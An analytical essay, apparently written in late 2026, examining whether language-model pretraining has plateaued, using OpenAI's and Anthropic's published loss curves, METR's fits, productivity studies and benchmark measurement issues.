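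But GPT-4.5 seems to have been on trend in both loss and benchmark scores. Newer results also make it unlikely that pretraining is exhausted. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a base model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost around $500,000 and used about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute. With ten times more compute, Magic outperformed every open base model on perplexity. Those runs were too small to show how much frontier models gain from more compute, but they leave little doubt that pretraining recipes had a lot of room to improve.

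Raschka thinks pretraining never plateaued but became boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. He expects some future gains to come from unglamorous decisions, such as how much code to include in the training text. OpenAI's faster progress since early 2026 fits that view. That progress doesn't quite rule out a bend in the scaling curve, because better methods could lower the loss each year even while the return on compute alone got worse.

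Only this explanation predicts that training runs with plenty of fresh text and no engineering faults will still miss their forecasts, and that larger runs will miss by more. In the version about capability, the loss would match its forecast but the benchmark scores would not.

### Which explanations fit together

Engineering trouble and McGrew's argument together are the most plausible explanation for OpenAI's smaller gains. The company reportedly finished Orion's first round of training in September 2024, the month it released o1. After a difficult and expensive run, it had a much cheaper way to improve its models and little reason to attempt a larger run until it had new data centers and better systems. It also had reason to keep its base models small, because small models are cheaper to serve and make each attempt in reinforcement learning cheaper.

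A shortage of text fits less well with the preference for small models, because a half-sized model must be trained on 2.4 times as much text to reach the same loss. A company that is short of text but has spare compute should build a larger model. Both explanations can still apply to the same company if it has enough text for its everyday models but too little for its flagship. Overtraining is mainly a risk for the small models, because they are trained on the most text per parameter.

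Most of the causes are reversible. Engineers can repair faulty systems, and cheaper hardware makes larger models affordable to serve. The advantage of reinforcement learning shrinks as companies spend more on it. A shortage of text is only partly reversible, because better methods stretch the supply but developers can't collect another internet's worth of text. If next-token prediction itself is reaching its limits, more compute won't help, and developers will need a different way to train.

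OpenAI's recovery in 2026 therefore counts most against the last explanation. It helps much less in choosing among the others, because the company seems to have changed its systems, methods and compute at about the same time.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | What would restore the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Good text ran short | At equal compute, fresh text beats repeated text by a margin that grows with scale | New data, or methods that learn more from the same text |
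| Large runs failed for engineering reasons | Failures differ by company, and a repaired system returns to the old curve with the same data and compute | Repairs and better fault tolerance |
| Reinforcement learning paid better | Large pretraining runs return when post-training costs about as much as pretraining | Rising costs of reinforcement learning, and new data centers |
| Smaller models were cheaper to serve | Companies keep larger, on-trend models in-house, and the models they sell grow as serving gets cheaper | Cheaper hardware for running models |
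| Long pretraining made tuning harder | After identical tuning, an earlier version beats the final one despite its higher loss | A different learning-rate schedule, or shorter pretraining |
| Next-token prediction yields less | A sound run with plenty of fresh text misses its forecast for loss or capability, by more at each larger size | A different training objective |

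## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves show

Before November 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining from benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. OpenAI published the losses of its base models on November 22, and Anthropic answered with its own on December 4, as part of a debate about whether to pace AI development by loss. The figures confirm that OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell quickly. Both companies plotted loss against date, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from extra compute.

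### OpenAI's base models

Pachocki gave figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored them on the same held-out text from its codebase. The values below appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (Synced).

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 |
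| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

A model's loss can be converted into the probability it gives the correct next token, taken as a geometric mean over all tokens. On OpenAI's code, this probability was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to 47%, to groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

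The flat stretch runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. It probably contains very few attempts to train a better base model, rather than a long series of failed ones. Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. If so, most of the points in the flat stretch are measurements of the same base model.

Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. For part of 2026, OpenAI was therefore bringing its new base models back to a level it had reached in early 2025.

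GPT-4.5 is the exception within the flat stretch, and the new figures allow a rough check on whether it was on trend. The irreducible loss of OpenAI's test text can't be much above 0.732, because the internal model has reached that value. If it is exactly 0.732, GPT-4 had 0.178 of reducible loss, and under the Hoffmann exponent ten times the compute should have left 70% of that. GPT-4.5 should then have scored 0.857, but it scored 0.876. If the irreducible loss is lower, the shortfall is larger. At 0.6, the tenfold increase in compute left 89% of the reducible loss, much as it would if the curve had bent.

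This is the skeptics' best evidence in OpenAI's figures, though several things weaken it. The Hoffmann exponent comes from ordinary text and may not hold for OpenAI's code. If GPT-4.5 used three times GPT-4's compute, which is the lower estimate, the predicted loss at the highest floor is 0.88, close to the measured value. The result also doesn't contradict Mark Chen's statement that GPT-4.5 performed as projected, since OpenAI made its projections from its own earlier models and may have expected a smaller gain.

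### METR's two-segment fit

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, one for the period before a break and one for the period after. Such a fit has this form, where t is the date and τ is the date of the break:

L(t) = c − s₁·t before the break

L(t) = c − s₁·τ − s₂·(t − τ) after it

The fitting program tries many dates for τ. For each date, it finds the starting level c and the slopes s₁ and s₂ that bring the lines closest to the points, and it keeps the date with the smallest total error. For OpenAI, the best-fitting break was in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR left the unreleased internal model out of the fit. Including it would probably have made the second line steeper.

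Scaling laws predict that if compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. Because the fall got steeper in 2026, something other than the usual growth in compute must have changed, unless the measurements are misleading.

However, the exact ratio is based on very little data. The fit estimates four numbers from at most 13 points. At least seven of the models came out before 2026, which leaves about six for the steep line. Several of the earlier models apparently share a base model, so the points are not all independent.

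The ratio is also unstable because the early slope is close to zero. Most of the fall before 2026 came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In the two years between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by less than 0.01, and the later fall would be more than 20 times as fast if compared with that period alone. The ratio is much smaller when only models that set a new record low are counted. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the record fell by about 0.066 a year, which is almost four times as fast as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 but only 1.3 times as fast as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5.

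METR's own range is four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). All of these fits show a clear acceleration within 2026. "Seven times" is best read as the result of one reasonable fit rather than a constant that can be projected forward.

### Anthropic's steadier fall

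Kaplan published Anthropic's losses from the first Claude model onward. 机器之心 read these values from the chart:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
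| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss was also flat for a time, but only from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview.

Whether Anthropic's loss then began to fall faster depends on which models are counted. Among released models, it fell by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, hardly faster than before. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, which would raise the rate to 0.031. Measuring to the November internal model instead gives 0.043 a year, about double the earlier rate. Techkoll reports that METR reached a similar view in an update to its post, which said that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly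 because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so its later fall stands out less.

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own text and in their own units, so Fable 5.2's lower loss (0.237, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) doesn't mean that it predicts text better. Faisal reports that Kaplan advises comparing only the shapes of the curves.

Even percentage declines in loss can mislead when the irreducible loss is unknown. Since March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out, OpenAI's loss has fallen by 16% and Anthropic's by 24%. But if the irreducible loss were 0.6 on OpenAI's text and 0.1 on Anthropic's, OpenAI would have removed 48% of its reducible loss and Anthropic only 36%. Neither company has published an estimate of its irreducible loss.

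### Whether the fall could be an artifact

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artifact, an explanation it considers doubtful but possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

A small test set makes the losses noisier, but probably not enough to explain the 2026 fall. OpenAI tests every model on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses together. The noise in a comparison of two models therefore depends on how much the difference between their losses varies from token to token. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1 nat, chance shifts its average by about 0.01 on 10,000 independent tokens. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is 14 times as large. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real error is larger, but the test set would have to be extremely small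 for noise to explain the whole fall. Noise could easily account for the difference between 0.904 and 0.902.

Ord has also objected that the test consists of code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so newer models could improve faster on OpenAI's test than at predicting text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on this. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and miscellaneous data newer than any of the models. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to Ivanov's main result, an estimate of how fast capability rises over time among models with the same loss.

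That makes Ord's objection less likely to matter much, but doesn't rule it out. Each of Ivanov's mixtures combined three data sets, but OpenAI used a single codebase, and the correlations between individual data sets were sometimes weaker. None of the 19 models was a closed frontier model, so the results would not show a sudden turn toward code at OpenAI.

A third possible problem is a change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched from cl100k to o200k between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token rises. If it produced 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.96 in the new units, and GPT-4o would be a clear improvement that the chart doesn't show.

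This artifact would therefore make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It can't explain the fall in 2026, because OpenAI switched tokenizers two years earlier. A tokenizer change could account for the whole fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer that cuts the same code into about 19% more tokens, and failed to correct for it.

### AI-assisted research or a released backlog

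If the fall is real, AI may have caused it by speeding up research. Coding agents can write and run experiments, so a company can test more ideas about data and training methods in the same time. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

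Outsiders can do little to check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores in several ways. In the version with a one-time jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Only two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, but one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

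nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that is still running, offers a different explanation of Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. This can't explain OpenAI's falling loss, which OpenAI measures before that stage of training, but it weakens the case for using Anthropic as evidence that AI-assisted research was behind it.

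gw instead attributes the 2026 fall at OpenAI to its backlog of research and unused compute, and considers it a mistake that METR's post left this possibility out.

A rough calculation suggests that such a backlog could be large enough. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, the Hoffmann exponent implies that moving from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's takes about 17 times as much compute, or the equivalent in better methods. If the irreducible loss is 0.6, it takes about 60 times as much. If methods become four times as efficient each year, two years of progress are equivalent to 16 times as much compute, and a training run four times larger raises that to 64 times. OpenAI had enough chips for such a run, since its fleet grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

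The timing also supports gw's explanation. dprkay guesses that better methods take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training. If so, a break in February 2026 would reflect research from 2025, before the models that Simon Willison credited with crossing a threshold in coding were publicly available. OpenAI had earlier access to its own models, but probably not early enough for them to have done most of that research. AI assistance more plausibly explains the improvement later in 2026, and it may also have helped OpenAI work through the backlog faster.

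Anthropic's published values also fit the catch-up explanation better than they fit AI-assisted research. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, Anthropic should show a break about as sharp as OpenAI's, since METR found strong signs of such assistance at Anthropic. If OpenAI was catching up, Anthropic should show a smaller break or none, because it had never stopped improving its base models. However, the internal models leave room for some acceleration at Anthropic as well.

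The two causes lead to different expectations for 2027. If the cause is a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once it runs out. OpenAI would take about two and a half months to get from the internal model's loss of 0.732 to 0.70 at the recent rate, but about a year and a half at the rate before 2026. Pachocki leans toward the faster outlook and writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

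### No matching break in capability

OpenAI's capability scores did not start rising faster when its loss started falling faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no break in its trend in early 2026, and neither does the METR Capability Index (MCI), described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, OpenAI's models gained about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, while their loss stayed almost the same. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they gained about 17 points a year, while their loss fell by 0.14.

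Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR note of December 5, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let models write at length, so progress in either ability raises the score. OpenAI's gains seem to have come mostly from the use of extra tokens while its loss was flat, and later more from better base models, so the score could keep rising at a similar rate throughout.

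The explanation is plausible, but it works only if progress in using tokens slowed at about the time that pretraining improved. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI had moved researchers and chips from work on using tokens to pretraining. METR's note presents the idea only as a possibility, and METR labels such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. Epoch AI does find an earlier acceleration in its index, at roughly the time reasoning models arrived.

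### Which explanations of the flat period survive

OpenAI's recent losses rule out a wall at around 0.90. The company's base models had been near that level since 2023, but next-token prediction could still be improved substantially. A bend in the curve is harder to rule out. GPT-4.5 improved less than the Hoffmann exponent predicts, and better methods could have lowered the loss in 2026 even if the return on compute alone had worsened. The plot of loss against FLOP that Raschka asked for would help settle this if it separated the effect of compute from that of better methods.

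A general shortage of text doesn't explain the two curves well, because Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. More compute probably wasn't the main reason for Anthropic's improvement, since most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under three times the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A shortage may still have affected the largest runs. GPT-4.5's developers said they were short of some kinds of data, and a shortage at that scale would help explain the model's small gain.

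The curves are no help in judging whether long pretraining makes later tuning harder, since both companies measure the loss before tuning begins.

Engineering trouble, better returns on reinforcement learning and the lower cost of serving small models all remain possible explanations, because each gives a company a reason to keep using an old base model and allows for a quick recovery once it trains a better one. The losses of Anthropic's three Sonnet models were almost identical for eight months while their capability scores rose, which suggests that reusing a base model can be an ordinary choice. OpenAI went much longer without a lasting improvement in loss, and its one larger model in that time was late, expensive and soon withdrawn. Engineering trouble is therefore more likely to have been part of the cause at OpenAI, although a company satisfied with its gains from reinforcement learning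 could have produced much the same curve.

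## Why a falling loss may not be felt as usefulness

Developers lower a base model's loss because they expect the finished model to complete more tasks, and they expect customers to pay for that. But a model can predict text better without completing more tasks, and it can complete more tasks without making anyone much more productive. Users may then see a plateau while the loss keeps falling.

### A few tokens decide a task

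Suppose a written proof is 1,000 tokens long, and whether it works depends on five tokens where the model has to pick the right next idea. An older model gives the right token a 10% chance at each of these points, and a newer model gives it 50%. The loss at each point falls from 2.3 to 0.7 nats, but the average loss per token over the whole proof falls by only 0.008 nats. The chance of getting all five right rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 32.

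The same drop in loss can also leave a model no more useful. If the newer model instead raised its probability for each of the other 995 tokens from 90% to 90.7%, the average loss would still fall by about 0.008, but the model would be no better at proofs. Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss but can be arbitrarily capable.

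Loss tracks ability better than these examples suggest. Raschka notes that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it still correlates with perceived performance. This is probably partly because models learn the easy tokens early, so a strong model can't lower its loss much further without improving on the hard ones.

### The S-shaped link between loss and success

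On many tasks, success follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls. A simple version is:

P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^((L − L₀)/w))

P is the success rate, L₀ is the loss at which the model succeeds half the time, and w sets how gradual the change is. In an invented example, L₀ = 0.80 and w = 0.02. As the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the success rate rises from 1% to 8%, 50%, 92% and 99%. The two middle steps add 42 percentage points each, while the first and last add only about 7 each.

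MMLU scores follow a similar pattern across model generations. Understanding AI lists 32.4% for GPT-2 (random guessing would give 25%), 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Post-training also contributed to these scores, and the test has a ceiling, so the scores don't reflect lower loss alone. But anyone who judged progress by MMLU saw a large gain in 2023 and very little afterwards.

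Each task has its own L₀, so the same drop in loss can transform one person's work and leave another's unchanged. Nobody knows these values in advance. When OpenAI published its chart, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as Don't Worry About the Vase records. Pachocki's expectation of transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 is therefore less certain than a forecast of the loss itself.

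### Small gains per step compound over long tasks

A tiny improvement can matter a great deal if a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
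|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. When per-step accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate doubles that length.

The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The paper notes that its assumptions resemble those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 drew the opposite lesson, that even a small error rate makes failure nearly certain once an answer is long enough. Both conclusions are correct for a fixed p, and the disagreement is about how far p can rise.

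Compounding reduces diminishing returns but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose that errors per step shrink in proportion to the reducible loss, which is only a guess. Under the Hoffmann exponent, doubling the length of feasible tasks would take a hundred times the compute, or almost three years of compute growth at the recent pace. METR originally measured a doubling every seven months. If the guess is anywhere near right, better methods and reasoning training must have contributed most of the growth in task length.

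Sinha's team tested the idea with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model is given a word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. The team tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning.

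All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would have shown almost no benefit from further size. But the larger models lasted much longer over many turns. The benefit didn't seem to diminish with size, although the researchers had at most four sizes from any one family and declined to fit a scaling law. Even the best model fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69, so its per-step accuracy must have dropped.

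Part of the drop came from the length of the conversation. To look for another cause, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled long conversations well but still had this weakness. The Qwen3 reasoning models did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

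Finally, the team put many additions into a single turn and found the largest number each model could get right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, 432 steps correspond to an accuracy of 99.95% per step, and 2,176 to 99.99%. A short test could hardly separate two models that close, yet GPT-5, which many users found disappointing, could do a task five times as long as Claude Sonnet 4 could.

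Keeping a running total is an artificial task, and the researchers consider progress on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real agents can also recover from mistakes. A coding agent that runs its tests can find a bug and fix it, so the formula may underestimate what it can do. But models fail many real tasks because one step is too hard for them, and greater reliability on the easy steps doesn't fix that.

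### Capability can rise without a lower loss

By loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, although o3 scored about 20 points higher on the capabilities index. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning or from writing out its reasoning before it answers. The jump from four additions to more than 100 shows how much written reasoning can help. Loss reflects only the first of the three parts into which Raschka divides the work: pretraining, which gives the model knowledge; post-training, which lets it access that knowledge; and the harness (the software that connects the model to tools and files), which lets it apply the knowledge.

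Anthropic's models show the same effect. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with the same loss. In 2026, an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. A gap that small may be noise, but it shows that even one company's models can rank differently by loss and by ability.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep, though one of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. It is harder to say which part of the reasoning approach caused the improvement, because heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another.

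Ivanov's 19 open-weight reasoning models, which range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, also show how much progress happens without any fall in loss. After correcting the base models' losses for differences between tokenizers, Ivanov fitted this equation:

index score = α + β·loss + γ·release date

The coefficient γ, the yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). The equation, which predicts scores from loss and date, accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

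The estimate has a few weaknesses. Nineteen models over 18 months is a small sample, and it leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. When Ivanov used only one lab's models, the estimate was less certain, though 52% stayed within the error bars. The date term includes the effect of everything else that changed over time, including any training aimed at the benchmarks. Open-weight developers may have learned from the outputs of closed models, which would make their post-training improve unusually fast.

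Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and the share clearly varies. At OpenAI, the share was close to 100% between GPT-4o and o3. It has probably been much lower since early 2026, because the company's loss has fallen quickly while its index scores have risen about as fast as before.

### Gains that users don't notice

Someone whose questions already get good answers has few chances to notice a better model. Suppose a person asks ten everyday questions a week, and the share of bad answers falls from 2% to 0.5%. The model now makes a quarter as many mistakes, but the person goes from seeing a bad answer about once every five weeks to about once every 20 weeks, so it could take months to notice any difference.

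People who notice that a model has improved may still benefit less than they expected, because the model does only part of their job. Software development is the best-documented case. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers, before and after the adoption. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

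Much less of this reached users. Releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The gain shrank at each stage of production. Developers who had adopted interactive agents produced 741% more lines of code, opened 65% more pull requests (changes submitted for review) and made 20% more releases, according to 虎嗅网's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

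They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity that low means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, the standard production formula becomes:

Y = (½·X^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is output, X is the work that AI speeds up, and H is the work that people still do, such as reviewing and testing. All three start at 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If X grows 2.8-fold, as commits did, output rises by 24%. However large X gets, output can't rise by more than 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but under them a far better coding model would add almost nothing more to output until it also took over some of the human work.

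The study may understate the benefit. A release is a crude unit, because it can contain a small fix or a year's work. The figures for interactive agents imply about five times as many lines per pull request, so each release may contain more than before, though some of the extra lines are surely padding. Many companies also update their software continuously without publishing releases on GitHub. But the study could also overstate the benefit if developers adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, since matching them with similar developers may not fully correct for that.

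A second study, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), used different data and also found a bottleneck. It analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output didn't rise in proportion. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of the bottleneck therefore comes from the quality of the changes, which better models could fix. We can't tell from either study how long the bottleneck will last, since an agent that reviews code well would remove part of it.

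### Task lengths inside companies

Benchmarks may also overstate how much real work a model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's for the same models. The best model from any company on September 1 had an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

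Naam blames the way evaluators build benchmarks. A computer has to be able to score each task as a success or a failure, which favors well-defined problems over the messy ones that fill most users' working days. If that is right, both measurements can be accurate, because they describe different kinds of work.

Naam responds to three objections. One is that the capabilities index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. This is a serious problem because the benchmark figures in the comparison were converted from index scores, not measured directly by METR. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare models from the same company.

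The third objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible, such as testing a research idea that was never going to work. An 80% threshold is very sensitive to such tasks. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the risk of failure per minute of work is constant, that roughly halves the measured horizon. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to about a quarter, and at 19.5% it shrinks more than 30-fold. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap or very little of it, depending on how common they are, which is hard to measure.

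A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted. It would shorten the horizon by the same factor every month and leave the growth rate unchanged. But four months is a short period, and employees may have started giving the models messier work as the models improved.

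## How measurement creates or hides a plateau

Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks. Their scores can level off while models keep improving, and they can rise for reasons that have little to do with better models. We have to rule out these possibilities before treating a flat or rising chart as evidence about scaling.

### Ceilings and floors

A benchmark can only compare models that get some of its tasks right and some wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models of very different ability can both score 0% or both score 100%. Models pass quickly through the range between those scores, so a single benchmark can't show a long-run trend.

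Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach on a benchmark. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, according to Understanding AI. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. If a model gets no credit for faulty questions, GPT-4's 86.4% means it missed 7.6% of the sound ones, and GPT-4.1's 90.2% means it missed 3.5%. On that assumption, the error rate on sound questions more than halved, though the score rose by less than four points.

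SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, had similar faults. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A better model can't gain points on a task if the tests reject its correct solution.

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a plateau near zero followed by a leap, because errors compound, as they do over long tasks. If all ten digits of an answer have to be right, raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% raises the share of correct answers from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023, when researchers were debating whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. They showed that some apparent leaps became smooth improvement when the scoring gave partial credit.

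ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, shows that a score near zero is a poor guide to later progress. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

### Scores that rise for other reasons

Leaked test questions can raise a score without any gain in ability. If a model has memorized a share c of the test and gets a share s of the other questions right, its score is:

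c + (1 − c)·s

A model that can solve half of a test's questions, and has memorized the answers to a random 20% of them, scores 60%. OpenAI's other complaint about SWE-bench Verified was that models had seen some of its problems in training. The benchmark therefore had errors that raised scores and errors that lowered them, which makes a flat or rising score hard to interpret.

Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a test without seeing the test itself. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index scores relative to Epoch AI's. Training this way isn't cheating, since it does improve a model at similar tasks. But developers can most easily improve what they can measure, so benchmark scores probably rise faster than ability at other work.

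Developers can also raise a model's score by using more inference compute on each answer. OpenAI does this with its Pro versions, which account for five of the 13 reasoning models that set records in Epoch AI's table. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points more than GPT-5.5. At the recent pace, a three-point gain takes between two and three months. Customers get better answers from the Pro versions but pay more for them, and the index doesn't account for the higher price.

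Changing the test setup can matter even more. On ARC-AGI-3, an adapted setup added almost 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the setup determines which company appears to be ahead. Keeping the setup fixed makes comparisons fairer but hides any gains from better software around the model.

### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around ceilings and floors by combining tests of different difficulty. Its basic equation is:

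score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A fitting program finds the values that best match all the known scores at once.

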